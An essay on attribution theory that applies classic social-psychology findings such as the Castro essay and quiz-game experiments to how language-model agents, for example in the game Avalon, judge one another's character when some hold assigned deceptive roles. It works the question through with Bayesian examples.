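# Role-conditional reputation and the fundamental attribution error in language-model agents

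## Character, circumstances and roles: the ideas needed

In psychology, attribution is the process by which an observer infers why someone acted as they did. The cause may lie in the person's character, in the circumstances, or in both. In scores of experiments, people have drawn conclusions about character from acts that the circumstances alone could explain. The question of why someone acted now also arises for language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model reads a situation, chooses actions and may keep notes between episodes. Such agents often work in groups, and some consult their notes on one another when deciding whom to rely on.

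Suppose three agents, A, B and C, share a task over several rounds. In the first round, C asks the other two what they have found, and both reply, "I'd rather not commit to an answer until we know more." A had instructions to deceive the group, while B had instructions to cooperate. At the end of the round, C learns of both instructions and has to pick a partner for the next round, when the instructions may go to different agents. C could judge both agents evasive. It could record A as a deceiver and B as careful, which fits the instructions but treats A's instruction as a trait of A. Or it could reason that the reply reveals little about A, since almost any agent with orders to deceive might have written it, and rather more about B, which had no orders to withhold anything.

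### Disposition and situation

A dispositional attribution explains an act by a lasting quality of whoever did it, such as honesty or skill ("B is a cautious agent"). A situational attribution explains it by circumstances, such as orders, incentives, missing information or an assigned role ("A had orders to deceive"). For a language-model agent, "disposition" can simply mean how the agent tends to behave across many different prompts, without implying an inner life.

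The vocabulary comes from the psychologist Fritz Heider. His doctoral work started from the fact that people perceive an object only through its effects on light or air, and have to reconstruct the object from those effects (Malle and Ickes, 2000, *Fritz Heider*). People report seeing a house and do not mention the sunlight that makes it visible. Heider called this reconstruction attribution. In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), he applied the idea to persons, whose motives and abilities an observer must reconstruct from what they do.

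Other psychologists had already complained that observers overlook people's circumstances when explaining their behaviour. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) begins its history of the problem with Kurt Lewin, who argued in 1931 that psychologists explained behaviour as Aristotle had explained falling stones, by the properties of the object alone. In 1949 Gustav Ichheiser called the everyday version of this habit "social blindness". Systematic theory followed in 1965, when Edward Jones and Keith Davis set out a model of how observers infer dispositions. Two years later Jones and Victor Harris tested one of the model's plainest predictions with essays about Fidel Castro and got an unexpected result. In 1977 Lee Ross gave the phenomenon its best-known name, the fundamental attribution error, and argued that it ran through a wide range of seemingly unrelated experiments.

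This research used only part of Heider's work. In *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*, Reisenzein and Rudolph attribute the direction of the research to a few influential interpreters, including Jones and Harold Kelley. Malle and Ickes object that these interpreters focused on the contrast between person and situation, whereas Heider cared more about the contrast between intentional and unintentional behaviour. He also counted motives and intentions as dispositions, along with stable traits. On his scheme, A's evasion had a personal cause, because it was intentional in whatever sense an agent's conduct can be. But the intention came from a prompt and may disappear with the next one. An opinion meant to guide later dealings with A has to concern what lasts, so for that purpose an intention supplied by a prompt belongs with the circumstances.

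Judgements of character also differ from judgements of responsibility and blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which applies the classical theories to language models, distinguishes causing an outcome from being responsible for it, and being responsible from being blameworthy. Coercion or mitigating circumstances can reduce or remove an agent's responsibility for an outcome it caused, or its blame for an outcome it is responsible for. C might hold A responsible for a misleading reply without concluding that A is dishonest in general.

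### The pattern and one explanation of it

The correspondence bias is people's tendency to infer a disposition that matches an act even when the situation constrained the act. The fundamental attribution error is an explanation of that tendency, namely that observers underrate the force of situations and overrate dispositions. Many writers use the two names interchangeably, but Gilbert and Malone keep them separate and describe underrating the situation as "merely one of several causes" of the bias.

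Their account divides attribution into four steps. The observer notices the situation, forms an expectation of how most people would behave in it, perceives the act, and compares the act with the expectation. The observer should draw a conclusion about character only if the act goes beyond the expectation. C could go wrong at any step. It might not know that A had orders. It might know, but underestimate how many agents would obey them, which is the fundamental attribution error proper. Knowing of the orders might lead C to read more deceit into A's reply than the words contain. C might also form a low opinion of A at once and then fail to correct it. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull demonstrated this last failure in 1988 with a silent video of a nervous woman, with subtitles giving the topics she was discussing. Viewers with no other task made allowance for embarrassing topics. Viewers who had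 to memorise the topics rated her as an anxious person whatever the topic was, even though they were rehearsing the information they needed. Telling C about A's orders would therefore fix only the first of these errors.

The wording of the question also matters. Many early studies asked people how far "the person" or "the situation" had caused an act. Gilbert and Malone compare this to asking whether a golf ball rolled because it was round or because someone hit it. Nearly every act has both kinds of cause, so the choice between them may reflect only a habit of speech. A rating of the disposition itself (how honest is A?) is easier to interpret. The same caution applies when a study asks a language model to sort causes into internal and external.

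Discounting, the reasoning that ought to hold the bias in check, means lowering one's confidence in one cause of an act because another possible cause is known to be present. Kelley's wording, quoted in Pirok's *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle* (1983), is that the role of a cause "is discounted if other causes are also present". Gilbert and Malone give the example of a balloon that rises on a windy day. It may contain helium, but its rising is no longer good evidence that it does. The principle does not specify how far confidence should fall. That is a matter of probability, which the Castro experiment raises in its simplest form. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) caution that a "bias" need not reflect illogical thinking.

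If behavior that fits a role reveals little about a person, behavior that goes against the role should reveal more. Jones, Davis and Kenneth Gergen reported this in 1961, and Calder (1974), in *Information Cues and Attributions based on role behavior*, calls it a classic finding. Calder examined a later experiment that had tried to extend the finding by varying people's occupations together with their conformity to a role, and produced evidence that the occupations alone could have produced the result. A role label can therefore change opinions of a person independently of what that person does. The original finding is also less secure than its reputation suggests, because Colomy and Rhoades, in *Role Performance and Person Perception*, ran an experiment in which behavior in and out of role was about equally informative.

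The actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency to explain one's own acts by the situation and the same acts in others by disposition. For example, someone who misses a deadline blames the workload, while a colleague puts it down to disorganisation. Across human studies the average effect is close to zero, but it does appear for negative events, such as a failed task.

### How an agent comes by a role, a memory and a reputation

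A developer usually gives an agent its role by writing a prompt that tells the model what part to play. The same model plays a different part when given a different prompt. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), a study of agents playing the hidden-role game Avalon, prints the prompts in full. An ordinary evil player receives its teammates' names and the order "Sabotage missions and deceive the good players!" An ordinary good player receives an order to identify the evil players and make the missions succeed.

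Memory is text too. A language model on its own retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the developer adds a store of notes outside it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the arrangement as a loop of writing, managing and reading. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) puts it in a formula, which in slightly rearranged notation runs:

yₜ ∼ f(φ(oₜ, sₜ) ⊕ ψ(Mₜ; qₜ); θ)

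Here yₜ is what the agent produces at step t, oₜ is what it observes and sₜ is any other information about its current state. Mₜ is the store of notes, and ψ retrieves the notes relevant to the query qₜ. The operator ⊕ combines these notes with the new observations, often by placing both in the prompt. The model's weights, θ, do not change. C's opinion of A can therefore affect C's conduct only as text that C reads back. If a note records "A was evasive" but omits A's orders, a later reader cannot take those orders into account when judging A's character.

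Ellawela's agents show the whole cycle. After each game, every agent learns all the roles and writes a short observation about each of the other players. At the start of the next game, each agent receives the accumulated observations and its own last three self-assessments, which it can use when it proposes a team or votes on one.

A reputation here is a stored opinion of a particular agent that affects how others treat it later. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports on pairs of language-model agents that made risky decisions together and judged each other's responsibility for the results. In the same kind of task, humans' judgements predicted how far they compromised with their partners, but the agents' judgements did not. An agent may state an opinion of its partner and then not act on it, so a study that collects only descriptions does not show that those opinions function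 as reputations.

### Whose role, when it is known, and how it was assigned

The word "role" can refer to the position of the agent being judged (the role of the judged), such as saboteur, executor or questioner, or to the position of the agent judging it (the role of the judge). Suppose that an agent writes a program that fails its tests. If another agent thinks worse of the author after learning that it had orders to plant a fault, the role of the judged has changed the judgement. If the author blames unclear requirements and a reviewing agent blames the author's carelessness, the role of the judge may explain the disagreement. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) treats roles such as executor and reviewer as "cognitive priors", meaning that they shape an agent's reasoning as well as divide up the work. Researchers can test for the effect of the judged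 agent's role by changing its label, and for the effect of the judge's role by giving the same record to agents in different positions.

Roles also differ in how much choice they leave a player. Gilbert and Malone distinguish between constraints that remove options and constraints that only change how attractive the options are. Avalon contains both. A good player on a mission cannot sabotage it, because the program plays the success card automatically, so the card is no evidence of loyalty. An evil player can play either card, and its orders only make one more attractive. An evil player who plays a success card early has therefore chosen to do so, though it may be part of a plan to win trust.

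An observer can make allowance only for a role it knows about, so it matters when the observer learns the role. While a role is hidden, conduct is evidence about the role as well as about character. If C knows that one agent in the group has orders to deceive, an evasive reply makes it likelier that its writer is that agent. Learning the role beforehand can also change how the observer sees the conduct. Gilbert and Malone describe a 1976 experiment in which Snyder and Frankel showed people a silent film of a woman being interviewed. Some viewers were told that the topic was politics, others that it was sex. Viewers who learned the topic after the film made allowance for it, and judged the woman less anxious by nature if the topic was sex. Those who learned it beforehand judged her more anxious by nature if the topic was sex, apparently because they expected nervousness and so saw more of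 it. By analogy, C might find A's reply shiftier if C had read "saboteur" first. Whether the order matters in the same way for language models is an open question, since an agent writing its notes after the roles are revealed may receive the transcript and the roles in a single prompt.

How an agent came by its role determines whether the role is evidence of its character. If a random draw made A the deceiver, the assignment reveals nothing about A, and any opinion of A must rest on what it did in the role. If a supervisor gives the reviewing job to whichever agent has made the fewest mistakes, being the reviewer is a fair sign of care. An agent that chose to be the deceiver when other roles were on offer has revealed something about its preferences by that choice. The same difference in opinion between agents in two roles can therefore be an error if the roles were assigned at random, but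 reasonable if they were assigned on merit or chosen by the agents.

### Too little account of the role, or too much

The classic error is to take too little account of the role. In the extreme case, called role neglect, an observer draws the same conclusion about disposition whatever the role, when the role should have changed it. A role-conditional reputation describes the same agent differently depending on the role it held when it acted. The worry about language-model agents is that those writing such descriptions take too much account of the role, so that a role A was assigned by chance continues to be taken as a fact about A. Treating the role as a trait means attributing to an agent's character what belongs to its assigned role.

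Humans can also overestimate a situation's influence. Gilbert and Malone cite a 1958 experiment by Strickland in which people attributed too much of an employee's honest work to a supervisor's monitoring, and so underestimated the employee's own honesty.

The two errors are hard to tell apart when conduct and role change together. If A sabotages a mission under orders and C concludes that A is treacherous, C has underestimated the orders as a cause of A's conduct. If A and B write the same sentence and C concludes that only A, who is under orders, is treacherous, C has read too much about A's character into the orders. A's reputation suffers equally in both cases, so identifying C's mistake requires comparing identical conduct under different roles.

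Such a comparison does not settle the matter alone, because the evidence may support a difference between roles. "Evasive under orders to deceive, frank otherwise" would be an accurate and useful description of A. An observer still has to work out in each case how large the difference should be, and in which direction. A and B gave the same evasive reply, but if chance decided who received which orders, a fair observer might have more doubts about B than about A. A's reply is roughly what any agent in its place would have written, while B held back without orders to do so.

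## The Castro essay experiment, and how far a constraint should change a judgement

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, tested a prediction about how observers infer a speaker's belief from a stated opinion. Whether the speaker chose to express the opinion should matter a great deal if it is unpopular, but little if nearly everyone holds it, because an observer would have guessed the belief anyway. Essays for and against Fidel Castro suited the test because few of the American students available for the experiment admired him.

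Fifty-one students at Duke University each read an essay of about 200 words on "Castro's Cuba". They believed that a student at the University of North Carolina had written it in a political science exam, though the experimenters had invented the student and the answer. The exam question appeared above the essay. One version told the student to criticise Castro's Cuba, another told the student to defend it, and a third left the choice open. Each reader then predicted how the writer would honestly respond to ten statements about Castro and Cuba. The total could run from 10, extremely hostile to Castro, to 70, extremely favourable. The readers' own scores averaged about 32. On average, they attributed these attitudes to the writer:

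| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |

If readers had inferred nothing about a writer's views from an assigned essay, the two averages in the lower row would have been equal. Instead, assigning the side only halved the gap. Readers also disagreed widely in the cell that averaged 44.10, where the variance was more than eight times the next largest. Some apparently took the pro-Castro essay as the writer's real opinion, while others dismissed it almost entirely because of the exam question.

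Jones and Harris had not expected this result, and at first suspected that some readers had overlooked the exam question or doubted that an instructor would set it. They therefore ran a second experiment in which the essay was the opening statement for a college debate, and a team adviser had either assigned the side or let the debater choose. Students know that debaters often argue for positions they reject. The assigned essays still produced averages of 41.33 and 23.74. Readers had noticed the constraint, since those who read the assigned pro-Castro essay rated the debater's freedom at 2.08 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers had to write an assigned essay themselves before judging someone else's, but this made no systematic difference.

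The second experiment also included debaters who disobeyed their orders. Some were told to attack Castro but wrote a balanced statement, and two groups of readers rated their attitude towards him at 42.00 and 39.33. Others were told to defend Castro and wrote the same balanced statement, and readers rated their attitude at 33.00. Readers were right to treat the departure from orders as a clue. But they judged a debater who had resisted orders to attack Castro to be no more favourable to him than one who had obeyed orders to defend him. Jones and Harris took this as further evidence that readers gave the orders too little weight.

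The writer had to find the arguments, and readers might reasonably have thought that someone who can produce a case for Castro on demand has some sympathy with it. In a third experiment, on racial segregation, listeners therefore heard a tape on which the speaker received a list of arguments before recording a speech. The content of an assigned speech still affected what listeners thought the speaker believed. Jones and Harris acknowledged that the speaker had some freedom to select and arrange the arguments. They would have expected no effect if the speaker had only read out a finished script under strong pressure. An agent ordered to deceive usually has similar freedom, because its orders do not dictate its sentences.

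They concluded that observers treat a constrained performance as "more informative than a rational analysis of act and context would suggest". They did not calculate how informative it would be under a rational analysis, and the later dispute is about that question.

### The case that it is an error

Gilbert and Malone base their argument on the discounting principle, and they point out that experimenters often assign people to situations at random. If a coin toss decides which politicians read a speech for abortion rights and which read one against, and all of them comply, the two groups hold the same views on average. An observer who rates the first group as more favourable to abortion rights must therefore be wrong about at least one politician.

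Ross's explanation is that readers of the Castro essays underestimated how strongly a debate coach can motivate a debater, so they thought the writer was only lightly constrained. People make a similar mistake about Stanley Milgram's studies, in which an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what seemed to be dangerous electric shocks. People who hear about the studies typically underestimate how many participants obeyed, and then conclude that those who did must have been unusually cruel.

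Gilbert and Malone accept that people make such mistakes but add two qualifications. First, underrating a situation can lead people to infer too little about character as well as too much. Someone who expects most of Milgram's participants to refuse will think that those who did refuse acted as anyone would, and will miss the evidence that they were unusual. Second, social psychologists make their experiments interesting by choosing situations whose power will surprise people, so their experiments cannot show how often people underrate situations in ordinary life.

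### The case against the benchmark

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, argue that the error lies in the standard psychologists used to judge the readers, which presumes that situations determine behaviour. The same researchers illustrate this reasoning in *The “Fundamental Attribution Error” is rational in an uncertain world* (2015) with a phone that will not charge. If the socket turns out to be dead, there is no longer any reason to suspect the phone, since a dead socket would stop any phone from charging. A debate coach cannot control debaters so completely. Some opponents of Castro will refuse the assignment or argue the other side, so an obedient pro-Castro essay is some evidence that its writer is not among the fiercest opponents.

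Suppose that 20% of students sympathise with Castro and would all write a pro-Castro essay on request, and that 60% of the rest would too. Of every 100 students asked, 20 sympathisers and 48 others write the essay. A reader of one of these essays should put the chance that its writer sympathises with Castro at 20 in 68, or about 29%, even though every student received the same request. If everyone had complied, the chance would have stayed at 20%.

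Jones himself later accepted much of this. In a 1971 paper with three colleagues, he conceded that inferring an attitude from a constrained essay is wrong only if everyone in that situation would comply. Otherwise, they wrote, it would be "very difficult if not impossible" to say whether the inference was a distortion.

Walker and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Sherman as evidence that compliance is incomplete. Under 70% of students in that study agreed to write an essay supporting a controversial university policy. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) reports that the study had 36 students in two groups of about equal size. In the group that simply received the request, 67% agreed. The other group first had to predict what they would do. Only 29% predicted that they would agree, and 33% then did. The 67% figure therefore rests on about 18 people,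 and a request from a researcher may also carry less force than an exam question.

Both sides of the dispute can use these numbers. A third of the students declined, which supports Walker and colleagues because it shows that the request did not determine what people did. The gap between 29% and 67% supports Ross because students who imagined the request greatly underestimated its effect on students who received it.

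For the Castro readers, however, the relevant figure is how much compliance they themselves expected. In 1995 Morris and Larrick repeated the Castro experiment and asked readers for the probabilities behind their judgements, such as the chance that an opponent of Castro would write the essay under orders. Walker and colleagues report that the readers expected about 85% of people to comply. This is well above Sherman's figure, so there is no sign here that they thought the instructions weak. The attitudes they attributed to the writer were also consistent with their own estimates.

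A 1982 experiment by Quattrone is a different problem for Ross's account. Readers learned what an author already thought about legalising marijuana, read the author's essay, and estimated how far the experimenters had pressed for one side. Even when the author's own opinion could explain the essay, readers inferred pressure in the same direction. If people habitually credit character and overlook circumstances, these readers should have explained the essay by the opinion alone. Walker and colleagues treat this result as the reverse of the Castro finding. Neither a personal nor a situational cause makes the essay certain, so knowing about one does not rule out the other.

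### A standard for a fair observer

If partial discounting can be correct, a charge of bias needs a statement of how much discounting is correct. Probability theory supplies one. The probability that an agent has a certain disposition, holds a certain role and performs a certain act is the product of three quantities: the probability of the disposition, the probability of the role given the disposition, and the probability of the act given both. Dividing this product by the overall probability of that role and act gives the probability of the disposition once the observer knows the other two. The divisor is the same for every disposition, so an observer comparing dispositions can leave it out:

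P(disposition | act, role) ∝ P(disposition) × P(role | disposition) × P(act | disposition, role)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for each possible disposition, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, uses an equivalent formula to identify when a constrained act reveals nothing about the person. Two conditions have to hold:

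- Whoever assigned the position did so without regard to the person's attitude, so that P(role | disposition) is the same for every disposition.
- The constraint is equally compelling whatever the person's attitude, so that P(act | disposition, role) is the same for every disposition.

An irresistible order meets the second condition, but so does a weak order that supporters and opponents would obey equally often. When both conditions hold, only the first factor differs between dispositions, so the observer should keep the opinion they already had.

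The first factor, P(disposition), is easy to overlook. An observer who attributes a popular opinion to someone who argued for it under orders may do so only because most people hold it. Forsyth (2004), in *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts*, asked 221 students how common support for seat belts was, then showed them an essay on the subject. When the writer had orders to argue for seat belts, the students' estimate of the chance that the writer favoured them rose only from 60% to 66.5%, not a significant change. When the writer had orders to argue against, their estimate of the chance that the writer was opposed rose from 26% to 54%. Both groups ended up leaning towards the view in the essay, but only the second had changed its estimate much after reading it. A measure of bias therefore has to start from what the judge believed before the act.

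The second factor, P(role | disposition), depends on how people get their roles. A debate adviser who says only "you will argue for Castro" may have chosen the debater who sounded most convincing on that side. Jennings points out that many experiments leave this possibility open. In his own study, 246 people read essays for or against the death penalty and learned that chance had decided the writer's side. Some still said that the writer had some control over the assignment, and they inferred stronger attitudes in the direction of the essay, averaging 1.21 compared with 0.73 for the rest. They had misread the instructions, but a stronger inference made sense given what they believed.

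For the third factor, the chance of the act given the disposition and the role, Walker and colleagues propose a simple model:

log [P(act) / (1 − P(act))] = s + d

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the act, which is zero when the act is as likely as not and positive when it is more likely than not. The strength of the disposition is d, and the strength of the situation is s. Positive values of either make the act more likely, and negative values make it less likely. Solving for the probability gives P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s+d)). Their example is a museum with a donation jar. If 73% of visitors give when nobody is watching, the typical visitor has d = 1. If 92% give when an attendant is watching, the attendant's presence contributes s = 1.5.

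In the model, discounting is a matter of degree. As s grows, nearly everyone performs the act, so performing it reveals less about the agent. When Walker and colleagues varied the numbers in their version of the Castro experiment, an ideal observer ignored an assigned essay almost completely only if compliance exceeded 98%. Adding s and d is a simplification because it assumes that a role shifts every agent's log-odds by the same amount. Orders to deceive might move some agents a great deal and provoke others to refuse. The two probabilities of the act would then have to be measured separately, though the general formula above would still apply.

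### The evasive reply, with numbers

The opening example had two agents giving the same evasive reply, A under orders to deceive the group and B under orders to cooperate. Suppose that each agent is by disposition either deceptive (d = +1) or open (d = −1), that the two are equally common, and that chance decided who got which orders. Suppose also that the loyal role discourages evasive remarks (s = −1) while the saboteur role strongly encourages them (s = +2). These values are invented for illustration. The model then gives:

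| | Chance that a deceptive agent makes the remark | Chance that an open agent makes it | Probability that the speaker is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, loyal (s = −1) | 50% | 12% | 81% |
| A, saboteur (s = +2) | 95% | 73% | 57% |
| Either agent, role ignored (s = 0) | 73% | 27% | 73% |

For B, the last column is 50 / (50 + 12), or about 81%. The remark counts much more against B, because only 12% of open agents in the loyal role would make it, compared with 73% of open saboteurs. A judge who ignores the roles gets 73% for both, which is too harsh on A and too lenient on B.

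A frank reply would have reversed the comparison between A and B. Frankness is normal in the loyal role, so it would only lower the probability that B is deceptive from 50% to 36%. A saboteur who replies frankly is defying orders, so the probability for A would fall to 15%. The same reasoning applies to the debaters who wrote balanced essays against instructions.

When roles are dealt at random, these movements cancel out. A saboteur in this example is evasive 84% of the time. Each evasive reply raises suspicion a little, while the occasional frank one lowers it a lot. Averaged over all replies, the fair judge's estimate for saboteurs stays at exactly its starting value of 50%, and so does the estimate for loyal players. The judge will think worse of some players than of others, but has no reason to think saboteurs are more deceptive on average.

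Now suppose that chance did not decide the roles, and that 70% of deceptive agents and 30% of open ones end up as saboteurs, perhaps because agents may ask for the role they want. The factor P(role | disposition) no longer cancels:

- For A, the saboteur, the two products are 0.7 × 0.95 and 0.3 × 0.73, which gives a 75% probability of being deceptive.
- For B, the loyal player, they are 0.3 × 0.50 and 0.7 × 0.12, which gives 64%.

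The order has reversed because A's presence in the role is now evidence too. Together with A's remark, which is still weak evidence, it outweighs B's more telling remark. The selection has to be fairly strong for this to happen. If 64% of deceptive agents and 36% of open ones became saboteurs, the fair judge would think equally badly of both players, at about 70%. With any weaker selection of this kind, the evasive loyal player would still deserve the worse opinion.

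### Role neglect, discounting and treating the role as a trait

Suppose again that chance dealt the roles. Four judges might then give the following probabilities that each agent is deceptive:

| How the judge reasons | B, loyal | A, saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Role neglect | 73% | 73% |
| Proper discounting | 81% | 57% |
| Role treated as a trait, but allowance made for the orders | 64% | 75% |
| Role treated as a trait, with no allowance for the orders | 54% | 86% |

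A judge who neglects the role rates the two agents equally. One who discounts for it properly judges the saboteur less harshly. A judge who treats the role as a trait reasons as if deceptive agents tended to become saboteurs (70% to 30% here), although the roles were not dealt that way, and so judges the saboteur more harshly. In the last row, the judge also ignores how the orders affected the remark and concludes that A is almost certainly deceptive, when the correct figure is 57%.

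The numbers in the third row were correct when agents could ask for their roles, because a chosen role, unlike a randomly assigned one, is evidence of an agent's preferences. A judge who does not know how the agents got their roles has to allow for both possibilities, so a fair estimate for the saboteur lies between 57% and 75%.

The mistake grows with repetition. Suppose chance makes A the saboteur in three games in a row, and a judge treats each deal as evidence that A is deceptive, using the same 70% to 30% ratio. Each deal multiplies the odds that A is deceptive by 7/3, so three deals multiply them by nearly 13. The judge is then 93% sure that A is deceptive before A has said anything, when the correct figure is still 50%.

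Learning that the writer had no choice halved the difference between the Castro readers' judgements of the two essays, so they did not show role neglect. The dispute is over whether they discounted the essays enough.

### Consistent reasoning and accurate conclusions

A judgement is internally consistent if it follows, by the rules of probability, from what the judge assumes. It is externally accurate if it matches the facts. One does not guarantee the other. For example, a judge who thinks that orders to deceive have little force, with s = 0.5 when the true value is 2, will correctly calculate from that assumption a 68% chance that A is deceptive, which is 11 points too high.

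The defence of human judges is mainly that they are consistent, and the evidence for this varies in strength. Morris and Larrick's evidence is the most direct because they asked readers for their assumptions. Walker and colleagues had no such measurements from the classic experiments, so they supplied plausible values, such as instructions that would persuade 88% of people with no leaning either way. With those values, an ideal observer produces the same pattern of judgements as the Castro readers. This shows that sound reasoning could have led to the readers' answers, but Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern would also appear if readers first assumed, wrongly, that the instructions were irresistible and then failed to discount accordingly. They prefer their own account because it is simpler.

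Other experiments suggest that people follow the rules only roughly. In Forsyth's seat-belt study, the students' own estimates of the quantities in the formula accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the attitudes they attributed to the writer. *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (Fischhoff and Shaklee, 1977) found that people became less confident in one cause only when they learned that a second had definitely had an effect, not when they learned that it was a possible cause. If judgements of agents follow the same pattern, merely mentioning that an agent had a role might not change them.

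The Castro experiments cannot show whether readers judged accurately, because the writers were fictitious and had no true attitudes. Jennings cites 1989 work by Reeder, Fletcher and Furman that used real writers, so accuracy could be checked. Participants judged essays that other participants had written under constraint, and the attitudes they attributed to the writers were closer to the essays than to what the writers said they believed. Jennings concludes that such judgements are probably inaccurate even if they are consistent, and that the error may come from what people assume about the force of requests.

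Given that conclusion, the two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Ross's fundamental attribution error is a mistaken assumption about how strongly situations affect behaviour, and a person can reason well from a mistaken assumption. Walker and colleagues accept that people may misjudge particular kinds of constraint, though they would call these specific errors and not a fundamental flaw in social reasoning. They also warn that anyone can make a bias look rational by building it into the observer's starting assumptions. One way to guard against this is to have someone other than the judge estimate the strength of the situation. Walker and Vul did this in 2021, when one group estimated how many players could toss a coin into containers of various sizes and another group judged the skill of players who had tried. The skill judgements fitted the first group's estimates, although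 nobody had checked those estimates against actual throws.

The defence also does not cover the quiz-game experiment, in which chance decides who asks the questions and who answers them. Walker and colleagues leave the experiment out because their model deals with the conduct of one person at a time.

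## The quiz-game experiment: judging people in roles dealt at random

Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz published the quiz-game experiment in 1977, the year in which Ross named the fundamental attribution error. Gaye Russell (1992), in *The Correspondence Bias: A Robust Phenomenon?*, describes how it worked. University students came to the laboratory in pairs, and chance made one student in each pair the questioner and the other the answerer. The questioner wrote ten challenging general-knowledge questions, put them to the answerer and said whether each reply was right. On average, answerers got four out of ten. Both students then rated their own and each other's general knowledge relative to their peers. In a second experiment, onlookers watched two people re-enact the game and made the same ratings:

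| Who gave the rating | The questioner's knowledge | The answerer's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Questioners | About average | About average |
| Answerers | Well above average | Well below average |
| Onlookers | Exceptional | About average |

In some pairs, the questioner read out questions that someone else had prepared. Answerers in those pairs judged the questioner to be less knowledgeable than did answerers who faced the questioner's own questions.

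Ross and colleagues took their results to support the actor-observer asymmetry. The questioners' ratings fit it, since questioners knew which subjects they had avoided and claimed no special knowledge. The answerers' ratings fit it badly. Answerers who had just missed six questions could have blamed the questions, but they rated themselves lower instead.

*Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996), an Australian study that found the effect again, suggests that both players were following a norm of modesty. A questioner who claims superior knowledge may look conceited, while an answerer who praises the questioner looks gracious. Modesty cannot explain the onlookers' ratings, because onlookers were not rating themselves. Their ratings are therefore better evidence that people failed to allow for the role.

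### What a fair onlooker would conclude

Chance decided the roles, as it does in the game of Avalon, so being the questioner was no sign of knowledge. But the role controlled what each student could display. Questioners picked ten things they knew and expected others not to know, and the game didn't expose the gaps in their own knowledge. Answerers could not choose the topics. Ross and colleagues compared this to a classroom, where a teacher can display knowledge and hide ignorance while the student can do neither.

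Suppose there are 100 facts of general knowledge. Everyone knows the 50 easy ones, and each student also knows a different mix of 20 of the 50 hard ones. The questioner picks ten questions from the 20 hard facts she knows. An equally knowledgeable answerer knows 40% of the hard facts, and so will get about four of the ten right. If the students swapped roles, the original questioner would also get about four right. These numbers are invented, but the real answerers also averaged four out of ten.

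In this example, the answerer's score is reasonable evidence of how many hard facts the answerer knows. The questioner's performance shows only that she knows at least ten, which is true of every student. By the probabilistic standard, an act that everyone in the role could perform should not change the onlooker's opinion of her. She would deserve some credit if her questions were harder than most questioners'.

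Assigning roles at random also provides the check on accuracy that the Castro experiments lacked. Apart from chance differences, the questioners as a group know as much as the answerers. A fair judge may rate one questioner above her partner, but over many pairs the two groups' average ratings should be the same.

The questioner and the answerer in the quiz game do different things, unlike A and B, who wrote the same evasive sentence under different orders. The experiment therefore tests whether judges correct for an advantage that comes with a role, not whether the word "questioner" changes their opinion of identical conduct.

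### Changing the questions and the score

Block and Funder argued in 1986 that the onlookers might have been applying a sound rule, that "better performance ordinarily implies greater ability". Students used to a pass mark of 50% could see four out of ten as a fail, and someone who asks hard questions may well know a lot. In the original experiment, women asked harder questions than men, the women's partners got fewer right, and the gap in ratings was larger, which supports Block and Funder's argument.

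Russell tested both halves of this argument on 100 students at Massey University in New Zealand. Each watched one of four videos in which two women drew cards for the roles and then went through the same ten questions. Half of the viewers believed that the questioner had spent ten minutes writing the questions, and the other half that the experimenter had supplied them. The answerer got either four or six right. Viewers then compared each woman's general knowledge with that of an average first-year student, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average ratings were:

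| | Questioner | Answerer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioner wrote the questions, four right | 66.66 | 45.20 | 21.46 |
| Questioner wrote the questions, six right | 75.20 | 61.04 | 14.16 |
| Experimenter supplied the questions, four right | 49.64 | 37.14 | 12.50 |
| Experimenter supplied the questions, six right | 54.73 | 55.51 | −0.78 |

Viewers who thought that the experimenter had supplied the questions rated the questioner close to 50, the neutral point. She still held the position, knew the answers and ruled on each reply, but this did not raise her rating. Viewers rated her highly only when they believed that she had written the questions. The quiz effect therefore seems to come mostly or entirely from what the role lets a person display, rather than from the role's label.

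The gap of 12.50 in the third row arose instead because viewers marked the answerer down for getting only four questions right; they did not rate the questioner especially highly. Whether they were wrong to mark the answerer down depends on how an average student would have done on the same questions, which nobody told them. The gap between two people's ratings is therefore an imperfect measure of role neglect, because some of it may be a fair judgment of one person's score.

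Viewers rated the questioner higher when the answerer did better. If they had judged the difficulty of her questions by how many the answerer missed, they should have rated her lower. They may instead have judged difficulty by how many of the questions they could answer themselves.

Two earlier experiments varied when people learned where the questions came from. In Davies's 1985 study, people who knew before the quiz that the experimenter had supplied the questions did not favour the questioner. Those who found out afterwards still did, though less than people who continued to believe that the questioner had written them. Hui and Ip reported in 1989 that the late correction made no difference. Having answerers prepare their own questions as a warm-up didn't help either. People favoured the questioner less when they learned that the answerer had gone on to beat the questioner in a written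 quiz. They seem to have revised their opinions more readily after getting new evidence about the players than after learning that the old evidence was worthless.

Knowing the situation early improved judgements in Davies's study but made them worse in Snyder and Frankel's silent-film experiment, perhaps because the behaviour in the film was more ambiguous. Viewers who expected a woman to be nervous could see nervousness in her face, but knowing who wrote a quiz question does not make it look any harder.

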